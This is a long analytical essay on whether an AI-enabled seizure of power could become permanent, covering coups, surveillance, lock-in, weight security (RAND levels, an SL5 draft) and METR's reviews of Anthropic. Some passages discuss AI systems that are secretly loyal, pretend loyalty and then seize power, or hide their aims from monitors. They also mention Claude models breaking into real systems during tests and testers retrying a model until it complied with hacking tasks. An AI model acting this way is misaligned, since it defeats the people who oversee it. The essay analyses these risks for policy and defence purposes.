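Automation may come too slowly to help a particular ruler. Davidson and colleagues write about AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. They called this far beyond the systems of April 2025. Hacking has advanced quickly since then, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, but no army can yet do without infantry. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition between armed forces will push them to automate, and that a plotter needs only part of an army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

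That reply is good on seizing power but weaker on keeping it. A few battalions can hold a capital for a week, but holding a large country for decades also takes police, tax collectors, engineers and people to repair the machines. A faction that seized power before AI could do most of this work would depend for years on people who could refuse, and during those years the older kinds of reversal would remain possible.

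The ruler's allies are another obstacle. Davidson and colleagues expect that a coup leader could eventually replace even close supporters with AI, but those supporters may see this coming. A general who helps to automate the army is making generals unnecessary, and so has a reason to stop the ruler while soldiers still take a general's orders. Splits between rulers and their allies have ended many regimes. A late split would be less likely to end AI-backed control, because the winner would inherit the machines and no longer need the losers. If the AI systems were secretly loyal to the ruler, the allies would have no warning.

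AI systems could also refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend training them to do so and to follow the law. This could be a stronger check than human conscience, because every copy of a model might refuse the same order at once. But in a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what the law is, and a ruler advised by a capable AI could prepare a plausible legal case. The people who train a model can also retrain it. Refusals by one company's models protect little if the government can buy from another, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in response to its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, argues that a model's personality, however good, "is never a substitute for our democratic process".

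A plotter who trusts machines with all the weapons also takes a risk. If the machines were only pretending to be loyal, no human forces would be left to control them, as a commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* points out. Davidson and colleagues agree that such a coup might succeed only until the AI systems seized power. The ruler would then lose control, and no other people would regain it.

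### Finding opponents early

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI cannot reliably predict who will oppose a ruler, because active dissidents are rare. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people flagged is a real threat. If the police pursue everyone flagged, they make enemies of people who had been obedient, but if they raise the threshold for suspicion, they miss real opponents.

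China's health codes, which gave people a colour that determined whether they could travel, show how central control can go wrong. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Anger at the system built up, protests broke out in several cities that November, and the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that better software will not solve the problem, because people change their slang, routes and apps once they know what the system looks for, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

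Their conclusion that "no amount of processing power" can change the arithmetic of rare events is too strong. A second check with the same accuracy, if its mistakes were independent of the first, would reduce the 10,000 innocent suspects to about 100 and still keep nearly all ten dissidents. A third would leave about one innocent suspect. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since an innocent person flagged by one program may also be flagged by the next. But a government with millions of AI agents could investigate 10,000 people closely, which the old secret police did not have the resources to do.

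False alarms also matter to a ruler mainly because the people they anger can resist. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women breaking its dress code, but they did not prevent enormous protests in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias against the protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The government stayed in power because it found enough people willing to shoot. With an automated army, it would not need such people and could tolerate far more false alarms.

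Caplan doubts that watching the public would prolong a dictatorship much. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the greater danger to such regimes was a secret sceptic inside the party who might one day lead it.

Sceptics of this kind are much more common than dissidents are in the general population. Suppose 1,000 officials are candidates for high office and 100 of them are secret sceptics. A test that is right 90 percent of the time flags 90 sceptics and 90 loyal officials. A ruler who rejects all 180 still has 820 candidates, of whom only about 1 percent are sceptics, down from 10 percent, and can tolerate losing the loyal officials. No one knows whether any test could detect loyalty with 90 percent accuracy, and officials would learn to fool it. Even so, the rare-events objection is much weaker for a small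 elite than for a whole population.

### Aims that outlive the ruler

Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Caplan points out that their governments were most secure when they performed worst, while millions starved, and became milder only under new leaders. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping effectively returned Chinese farming to private hands. Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of control. Caplan concludes that these systems changed because successors were unwilling to keep accepting the losses the old policies caused, even though the governments could have sustained them.

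Caplan admits that he has few cases, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as only one. Nazi Germany fits his account only in part, because foreign armies defeated it before Hitler needed a successor. But if he is right that succession is the weak point, a technology that solved it would remove one of the main causes of past recoveries. In 2008 he named life extension, brain scans for disloyalty and genetic selection of obedient citizens as possible examples.

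AI offers a more direct solution, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Lock-in means that those in power can keep a state of affairs in place indefinitely despite opposition. Human successors have their own opinions, but a ruler could leave power to an AI system whose goals are stored as digital data. Computers can keep many copies of that data, compare them and correct any that have changed. If the system met a situation its instructions did not cover, its operators could consult an unaltered copy of the original system. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution built this way could pursue the same aims for millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.

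The argument assumes that engineers can give an AI system exactly the goals they intend, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably. Copying the system exactly would also preserve its makers' mistakes. If the ruler described the goal badly, the system might protect the wrong thing or treat the ruler's change of mind as an attack. A regime that cannot change may also cope badly with a new disease or a failing economy, although this endangers the regime mainly if it has rivals.

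Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". But his doubt is about societies that stay stable for billions of years, and a captured AI regime could support premise 3 without lasting nearly that long. If it outlived everyone who was an adult when it began, it would be irreversible on any timescale that mattered to them.

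### No outside rival or example

Caplan thinks that successors lost faith largely because they knew life was better in other countries, either from travelling or from reading reports by people who had. A government could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it would stop learning from foreigners and fall behind other countries, perhaps until they could remove the government at little risk. Under a totalitarian world government, officials would have no better system to look at, and the economy could stagnate safely because no other country could overtake it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that ordinary citizens could not escape bad policies by moving abroad.

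Caplan admitted that his numbers involve guesswork, but he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. These are one economist's judgments, but the 250-fold difference shows how much his worry depends on whether any country remains outside the regime.

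The absence of neighbours might matter less than Caplan supposes. People under a new world government would remember the old countries, and their grandchildren could read about them unless censors reached every book. A world government can also break up. Caplan says secession would threaten a world of a few totalitarian states, because one of the new countries might liberalise and make the others look bad. A province that left a world state could do the same if it could defend itself.

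However, North Korea shows the danger of relying too much on outsiders. It has had a richer and freer neighbour for decades, yet the third ruler from the same family is in power. Other countries have not removed the regime because a war would be terrible and because the regime has had nuclear weapons since 2006. An outside rival makes rescue possible, but it may decide that the likely harm is too great.

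A world government could also emerge, without anybody planning it, from the first project to build AGI, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains. Whoever runs the project decides whose instructions the AI follows. If the AI can do AI research, it may improve itself very quickly, in what is called an intelligence explosion. The project could then get far enough ahead to build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The note calls this speculative and its recommendations "weakly held", but says that current evidence cannot rule out an intelligence explosion fast enough to make it possible.

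Caplan rejected a similar idea in 2008 because he thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country to make such a breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to subdue the rest. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic and the short lag between open models and the leading ones support him so far. But the lag could matter more if progress accelerated. At ten times today's pace, a nine-month lag would amount to seven and a half years of progress at the current rate. Followers would also have their own AI researchers by then, so they might catch up faster. Much depends on whether the leader can slow the others down, and Davidson and colleagues mention buying up chips and sabotaging rival laboratories as ways to do this.

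### One capture in three settings

A president's faction could replace the leaders of the body that controls dangerous AI in order to use that body against its opponents and never leave office. What the faction could then do depends on what the body controls, which differs between a licensing agency, a country's only advanced AI project and the world's only one.

| | Licensing agency in a democracy with rival labs | Sole national project | Sole world project |
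|---|---|---|---|
| Can machines replace people who might refuse? | No, the agency has none | Yes, once the army and civil service rely on the project's AI | Yes, in every member country that relies on it |
| Can the faction find dissent early? | Only if the labs help | Partly, at home | Partly, everywhere |
| Can its aims outlast its leaders? | Not if it loses an election | Yes, if the AI stays loyal | Yes, if the AI stays loyal |
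| Who remains outside? | Labs, courts, voters, other countries | Other countries, perhaps with weaker AI | Nobody with comparable AI |

The licensing agency has lawyers and inspectors but no advanced models of its own. It can refuse licences to labs that serve the opposition, and it may press others to hand over their users' conversations. The labs can sue, their engineers can tell reporters what the agency demanded, and voters can elect a president who will replace the agency's leaders. None of the four premises fully holds. The capture could still last for years, as the older cases did, but AI has not made it harder to reverse.

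Capture could become permanent if the faction used the agency to eliminate the rivals. It could reject every application except those of one friendly company, then make sure that company supplied the army. Each refusal might look like an ordinary safety decision. After a few years the country would have a single national project that nobody had voted for.

In Forethought's earlier note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson give three reasons why such a project would concentrate power. No competing lab would have both the knowledge to spot misconduct and a motive to expose it. The public would get weaker AI, and get it later, because the project would have no competitors to outsell. And the project would be closer to the government, since a president can monitor one organisation more easily than five. A law could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models.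 But Hadshar and Davidson point out that such a policy would be easier to reverse than the commercial pressure that makes competing companies share their models to survive.

Their best guess is that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power. They call the guess very uncertain, and think no one should be very confident that centralisation would be good. Davidson and colleagues also advise against it "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks", such as theft or a reckless race between companies.

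In the captured national project, the first three premises could hold within the country if the army and civil service had come to depend on the project's AI, but the fourth would not. Davidson and colleagues write in a footnote that if coup leaders control only one state, outsiders could prevent lock-in. According to Forethought, other countries could threaten war, or withhold the parts needed to make chips, until the project gave them access to its model weights. But the footnote adds that governments might sign treaties not to interfere with one another and lock those in too. The captured country could then become permanent within its borders, like a more capable North Korea, because nobody outside was willing to act.

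That protection lasts only while other countries can resist. If the project gained a large enough lead to disarm them, the national regime would become a world regime, and the fourth premise would also hold.

A world project could also begin as a joint venture. Forethought argues that if the first AGI project is likely to become a world government anyway, several democracies should run it together, so that the others could resist if one member turned authoritarian. It suggests fixed voting shares, because otherwise a country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. It also proposes that the first arrangement expire after some years, as the founding agreement of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. These measures make capture less likely but would do little after it happened, since a faction that controlled the only advanced AI could ignore the expiry date.

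The coalition also removes some of the outsiders who could stop it. It might include every country that makes essential chip parts, so nobody could withhold them. Suppose a national project has a 10 percent chance of capture and a coalition has 5 percent. Suppose also that the coalition has an 80 percent chance of dominating the world and the national project has 30 percent. If capture and dominance are independent, the chance of a captured world government is

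coalition: 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 percent

national project: 0.10 × 0.3 = 3 percent

With these invented numbers, the national project is slightly safer for the world, though worse for its own citizens. If its chance of dominance were 60 percent, its risk to the world would rise to 6 percent and the coalition would be safer. Forethought's recommendation is therefore sound if, as it assumes, the first project may well end up ruling everyone. For those who doubt this, as Caplan does, sharing the project among governments could increase the danger. The note says it is not arguing for its proposals all things considered.

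### Exclusive capability and what remains outside

The joint council that Scher and colleagues propose would be as centralised as the sole world project, but it would forbid the most dangerous training runs instead of carrying them out. A faction that captured it would gain inspectors, lists of chips and the power to refuse permission, but not an AI system that could replace soldiers or choose loyal successors. The faction could do great harm, but the member countries would still have their own armies and could stop obeying the council.

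The council would become much more dangerous if it secretly exempted itself from the ban. It would know where all the large chip clusters were, and could let one member train a powerful model on them while inspectors kept everyone else from doing so. Within a year or two, the ban might have left the world with only one project building powerful AI. It is therefore crucial that the members of a worldwide ban be able to detect an exemption before anyone benefits from it.

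A permanent takeover could also happen without a central control regime. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company's AI begins to improve itself, takes over most kinds of work and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the company's chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones. The company gets far ahead and keeps its best systems to itself, although no agency has restricted anyone's access to AI.

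Whether capture becomes permanent depends on how much capability the captured organisation holds exclusively and how much remains outside it. The number of bodies that make the rules doesn't reliably indicate either. When a single agency licenses five comparable labs, a lot of capability remains outside the agency, whereas very little remains outside when five agencies all rely on one company's AI, because secret loyalties in that company's models would affect all five.

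Access to AI that the regime can withdraw should not count as outside its control. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with about 50 organisations, but it could have cut them all off. A faction that captured the company might have started by cancelling every account except its own. Rival developers' models and open-weight models on other people's machines would have kept running.

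## Layered safeguards inside the regime

A company or agency can put several safeguards between an attacker and whatever it guards, so that when one fails, the others still protect something. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Premise 1 of the case against central control leaves out this possibility by treating a regime as a single point of failure. Defence in depth can turn one complete failure into a series of partial ones if the safeguards do not all fail for the same reason and nobody can switch them all off.

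### Four jobs for a safeguard

A safeguard can prevent a breach, detect it, limit how much the attacker gets, or help to restore the protection afterwards.

| Job | Examples | Effect on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Few people with access, a network with no outside connection | Makes it rarer |
| Detect | Logs, alarms for unusual transfers, decoy files | Lets the response start sooner |
| Limit the loss | Caps on outgoing data, knowledge divided among teams | Makes it partial |
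| Restore | Cancelling keys, rebuilding servers, patching software at risk | Makes it recoverable |

All four safeguards mattered in a breach at Anthropic in spring 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Prevention and detection both failed, since Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip after several weeks. But the loss was limited because the key did not give the contractors access to the model weights, and Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. This may be the same intrusion that Bloomberg reported, since the dates fit.

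Limiting the loss is especially useful for model weights. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, a thief could copy the 1,000 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model in a little over two hours. If the hardware let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the building, the theft would take 100 days. If the company caught the thief after 30 days, the thief would have less than a third of the file, which would probably be of little use without the rest.

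Ten gigabytes a day is still enough for more than a billion words of text, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study based on interviews with 32 experts, reports a heated debate about limits on output. Some experts thought the limits would be very effective and hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it.

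The right safeguard also depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers from its own models, discusses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It covers both reviewing a model's actions afterwards and blocking an action before it happens. Reviewing actions afterwards can be enough if the model has changed code that an engineer can restore, but it is too late if the model or a thief has already sent the weights to an outside computer.

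RAND deliberately leaves out planning for harm after a theft. Its measures mostly aim to prevent and detect theft and to limit what can be taken, so a company could follow all of them and still have no plan for dealing with a stolen model.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose that three safeguards stand between a thief and a model's weights, and that each fails in 10 percent of attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same attempt is

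0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. One safeguard alone would fail a hundred times as often.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The shared cause occurs in 1 percent of attempts, and each safeguard fails for reasons of its own in another 9 percent. The chance that all three fail is then about

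0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.010729

or 1.07 percent, more than ten times the earlier figure. Three safeguards are still about nine times better than one. But nearly all the remaining risk now comes from the shared cause, so further safeguards with the same weakness add almost nothing.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
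| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 1.00% |

Reducing the shared cause works much better. If a twentieth of each safeguard's failures were shared instead of a tenth, three safeguards would fail together about 0.6 percent of the time, less often than eight safeguards do in the last column.

The assumption that a tenth of failures are shared is invented, and it may be too low for security, because thieves look for one weakness that gets them past every safeguard, whereas machines break by accident. If half of the failures were shared, three safeguards would fail together 5 percent of the time, half as often as a single safeguard. Thieves can also try repeatedly. Over 50 independent attempts, a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt grows to about 5 percent, and a 1.07 percent chance grows to about 42 percent.

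The arithmetic holds only if the thief has to get past every safeguard. RAND warns that a company with otherwise comprehensive security can still lose its weights if a less secure copy exists. If a forgotten copy sits behind a single safeguard that fails 10 percent of the time, the thief's chance of success is back to about 10 percent, however well the company guards the original.

### Where shared causes come from

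Management is one likely source of failures that affect every safeguard at once. The same executives set the budget and deadlines for all of them, so a rush to release a model can weaken them all together. Good alarms do not help if managers have taught staff to keep a test running after one goes off. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm.

Several safeguards may also depend on one supplier. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, all during tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' own safeguards for the tests, so it was relying on the partner's isolation, which failed.

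The contractors' platforms had a similar weakness. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment, says that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its filters for chemical and biological dangers for eleven months. The contractors who misused the API key were working on the same platforms where the filters were off. Weak supervision of one part of the business thus undermined the controls on both who could use the models and what they could ask.

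The more access an insider has, the more deliberate damage they can do. An administrator who can read the weights, edit the logs and delete the backups can single-handedly defeat prevention, detection and restoration. Requiring a second person's approval is one remedy, but it fails if both people obey the same dishonest superior.

A newer shared cause of failure is the use of AI models to check similar models. When Anthropic widened its search for further break-ins, Claude reviewed 9.2 million records flagged by an initial scan. Using a model made sense because no team of people could read that many records in a few weeks. The *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. But if Claude fails to recognise some kind of action as wrong, both the copy that takes the action and the copy that reviews it may miss the problem. Using another developer's model as the reviewer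 would reduce this risk but not remove it, because models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study identifies 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to armed break-ins. It defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers | Typical measures |
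|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not specified | Standard cloud security, two-step logins |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers looking for easy targets | Not specified | Weights kept only on guarded servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Two | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Four | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output |
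| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Eight | Storage cut off from every outside network, verified hardware |

The number of layers rises because stronger attackers are more likely to have a way past any one of them. A company at SL3 has to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. States may know of many unreported software flaws, and their methods may be years ahead of public knowledge. RAND's requirement that the layers be independent is therefore at least as important as their number. RAND also warns that spending more on one kind of defence cannot make up for a gap in another.

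The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the highest. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft sets out what it would take to defend against an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. That is ten times as many people and a hundred times as much money as in RAND's description of an ordinary operation by a leading state.

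In the draft's design, the company develops its models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights stay in separate enclaves that run only approved code, each inside a single building. A physical limit on data leaving an enclave should keep the weights in even if the other security measures fail. Other parts of the design are meant to reduce shared causes of failure. For example, links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic.

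Some of these measures take years. A company has to plan windowless buildings with shielding against radio signals before construction begins. It also needs AI chips that can keep the weights secret from the computers the chips are plugged into, and chip makers have to design that feature in from the start. The task force wants companies to have the slow parts ready by 2028 or 2029, so they could move to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

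The models that most need this protection could exist before the buildings do. The draft is mainly for a company close to automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led RAND's study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

Money and time may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Screening outside data for material meant to sabotage a model is also an unsolved research problem. An attacker could corrupt the training data and the software together.

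Companies do not publish their security levels, so estimates are informal. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the task force and talks to these companies, but this is one person's impression from 18 months ago. If a typical laboratory has advanced a full level since, it is now at about SL3, which is not enough to stop the best state hackers.

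### How far METR trusts the safeguards

A company with good security may still be unable to control its own models. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the new rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

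The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

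Limited model capability is an uncomfortable basis for safety, because AI companies are working hard to make models more capable. A more capable model could weaken several safeguards at the same time, since it would be better at hiding its aims, finding flaws in its test environment and writing harmful code that reviewers approve. In its report, Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is "likely to be mitigated", but that mitigation is only "somewhat likely" in the worst case, where misalignment is both pervasive and unknown.

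The review is limited evidence of how well the safeguards work. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they judged the company's argument without testing the safeguards. They also considered misbehaving models, not thieves. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the same defences to work against both, but a company could still handle one well and the other badly.

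METR had much more access for its next review, which covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but had doubts about whether the company would notice when that conclusion stopped being true.

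### Safeguards that leaders can switch off

All these safeguards belong to the organisation they protect, so the people who run it can switch them off. They often do this for good reasons, as in the hacking tests that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses. But an executive could also switch them off to get an unrestricted model for spying on opponents.

RAND did not design its security levels to solve this problem. Most of its analysis of states assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights in secret. It warns that companies will have a much harder time protecting the weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. Under the draft SL5 standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its secure buildings. This is sensible protection against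 a foreign spy but little use against a chief executive who can replace the security officer.

In the arithmetic of layers, a common owner is a shared cause that covers every failure. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a regime's leaders decide to abuse it. If they control all three safeguards, the chance of a successful abuse is still 10 percent. If three other parties each control one, and each has a 10 percent chance of giving way, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent, even when a tenth of those failures are shared:

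0.1 × (0.01 + 0.09³) ≈ 0.001

If one president can dismiss all three parties, they are not really separate, and the figure moves back toward 10 percent.

Some safeguards are harder to remove than others, even for their owners. An administrator can change a software setting in a minute, perhaps without anyone noticing. Removing a physical limit on outgoing data takes time and technicians, so more people find out and somebody may object. Such a limit can slow leaders down, but it will not stop patient ones who choose loyal technicians.

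| Job | Against thieves | Against the regime's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Restricted access, isolated networks | Approval by several parties before the rules change |
| Detect | Internal alarms and logs | Outside inspectors, copies of the logs held elsewhere, protected whistleblowers |
| Limit the loss | Caps on outgoing data | Comparable models in other organisations |
| Restore | New keys, rebuilt systems | Courts, legislatures, elections |
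| Suitable owner | The regime's security staff | People whom the leaders cannot dismiss or overrule |

Anthropic has moved partway toward outside ownership. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

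METR had less authority over Anthropic than a supervisor has over a bank. A bank supervisor's powers come from a law that the bank cannot repeal, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. It did not use that right, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. For the November review, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR was free to disclose any removals and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

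Even so, Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR entirely. An evaluator without the power to stop abuse may still notice it and make it public. Abuses by American intelligence agencies lasted as long as they did partly because nobody outside knew about them. If Anthropic suddenly expelled its evaluators, that would also be a warning. METR could therefore plausibly detect abuse by Anthropic's leaders, but someone else would need the power to stop it.

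Security against thieves can make it harder to guard against abuse by a regime's own leaders. The draft SL5 standard calls for intensive monitoring of the most trusted staff and restrictions that continue after they leave. These rules hinder spies, but they could also discourage employees from reporting abuse and help leaders identify those who do. Inspectors help guard against such abuse, but each one is another person a foreign agency could bribe. A regime can reduce this conflict by giving inspectors access to the logs and the legal power to halt work, but no means of copying the model weights.

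The state is the obvious body to grant that legal power, and Thiergart argues that SL5 will require government and industry to work together. But if one government department vets the staff, helps guard the buildings and appoints the inspectors, a faction that captures the department controls both sets of safeguards. It would help to divide these jobs among bodies with different leaders, such as a legislative committee that employs the inspectors and a court that holds copies of the logs. The committee and the court would still depend on officials willing to carry out their orders, and an army of AI systems loyal to one leader could remove that protection.

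## What the answer means for distributed defence

Supporters of distributed defence already plan for the situation a thief creates by publishing a model's weights. Kapoor and Narayanan expect dangerous capabilities to become widely available whatever governments do, so they want AI-assisted searches for software flaws at schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. Publishing stolen weights leaves society in much the same position as open access would have, except that the defenders may be unprepared. The government could have prepared them by funding defence as well as control.

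A secret theft can be worse than open access, because the thief may have a capability that defenders lack. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed human experts for years and that anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. After a secret theft, a foreign intelligence service might have the model while a hospital's software supplier doesn't. The owner could offer its own copy to defenders, but only if it knows about the theft.

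People disagree about how bad a leak would be. In April 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Claude Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert thinks this is exaggerated (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights, attacks would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert judges that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 had already reached Mythos Preview's level, and that little had visibly changed in the month after its release.

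After "Black October", when many critical flaws in widely used software were disclosed, Lambert became nervous about the claim but still largely defended it. One quiet month was not strong evidence, since criminals need time to turn a new model into attacks. The disclosures do not prove Wiblin right either, because people often disclose a flaw so that its owner can fix it.

### Open release is irreversible too

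A critic who rejects central control because nobody can recall stolen weights should be at least as worried about publishing weights on purpose, which makes the same loss certain rather than possible. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards for everyone or withdraw the model. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers tried again until it complied.

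Distributed defence does not require open release, though. A hospital can patch its computers and a DNA supplier can screen its orders while the most dangerous weights stay private. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose long-term restrictions on open-weight models mainly because they expect governments enforcing them to move from restricting downloads to licensing ordinary access, and then perhaps to controlling what researchers may publish. Someone could accept that argument and still think that a particular company should keep a particular model private.

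Irreversibility also has benefits. As AISI notes, users can depend on an open-weight model because its provider cannot change or discontinue it. Hugging Face needed such a model in July, when hosted ones refused to analyse the break-in. People could also keep running published weights if a faction captured the company that made them. These benefits may outweigh the permanent risk for a model that helps defenders about as much as attackers, but they are much less persuasive for one whose most distinctive skill is designing pathogens.

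### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models limits what central control can achieve. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to match an open model's score on an index of general ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses its own index. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which promotes open models, compares the length of the tasks that each kind of model can complete.

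Two other estimates are about hacking. The British institute gave models 70 short tasks and also let them act on their own in simulated company networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026, best open model | General | 93 days |
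| Raschka, December 2026, best American open model | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, average since January | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the public figures may understate the lag. The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December because no better open model had appeared.

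The figures also leave out unreleased models, so defenders who get early access to one, as Anthropic's partners did in April, have longer to prepare than a comparison of public models suggests.

AISI's next analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), shows that a restriction may work only briefly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone has been able to download since November, matched the restricted Mythos 5 on three new test networks. The two models were released about five months apart. The networks were simulated, and neither model completed the hardest one, but on this evidence Anthropic's restriction no longer keeps that level of hacking ability from anyone with the computing power to run Kimi.

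Governments seem to be adjusting to this. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, has issued a call to action. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, interprets it to mean that the alliance no longer thinks powerful AI hacking can be limited to people with good intentions. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

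### A permanent loss that is not sudden

A control regime can therefore lose control of a capability without any theft or takeover. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, distinguishes the moving frontier from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The best model of the day may need an enormous cluster of chips, but once somebody has reached a given level, matching it gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

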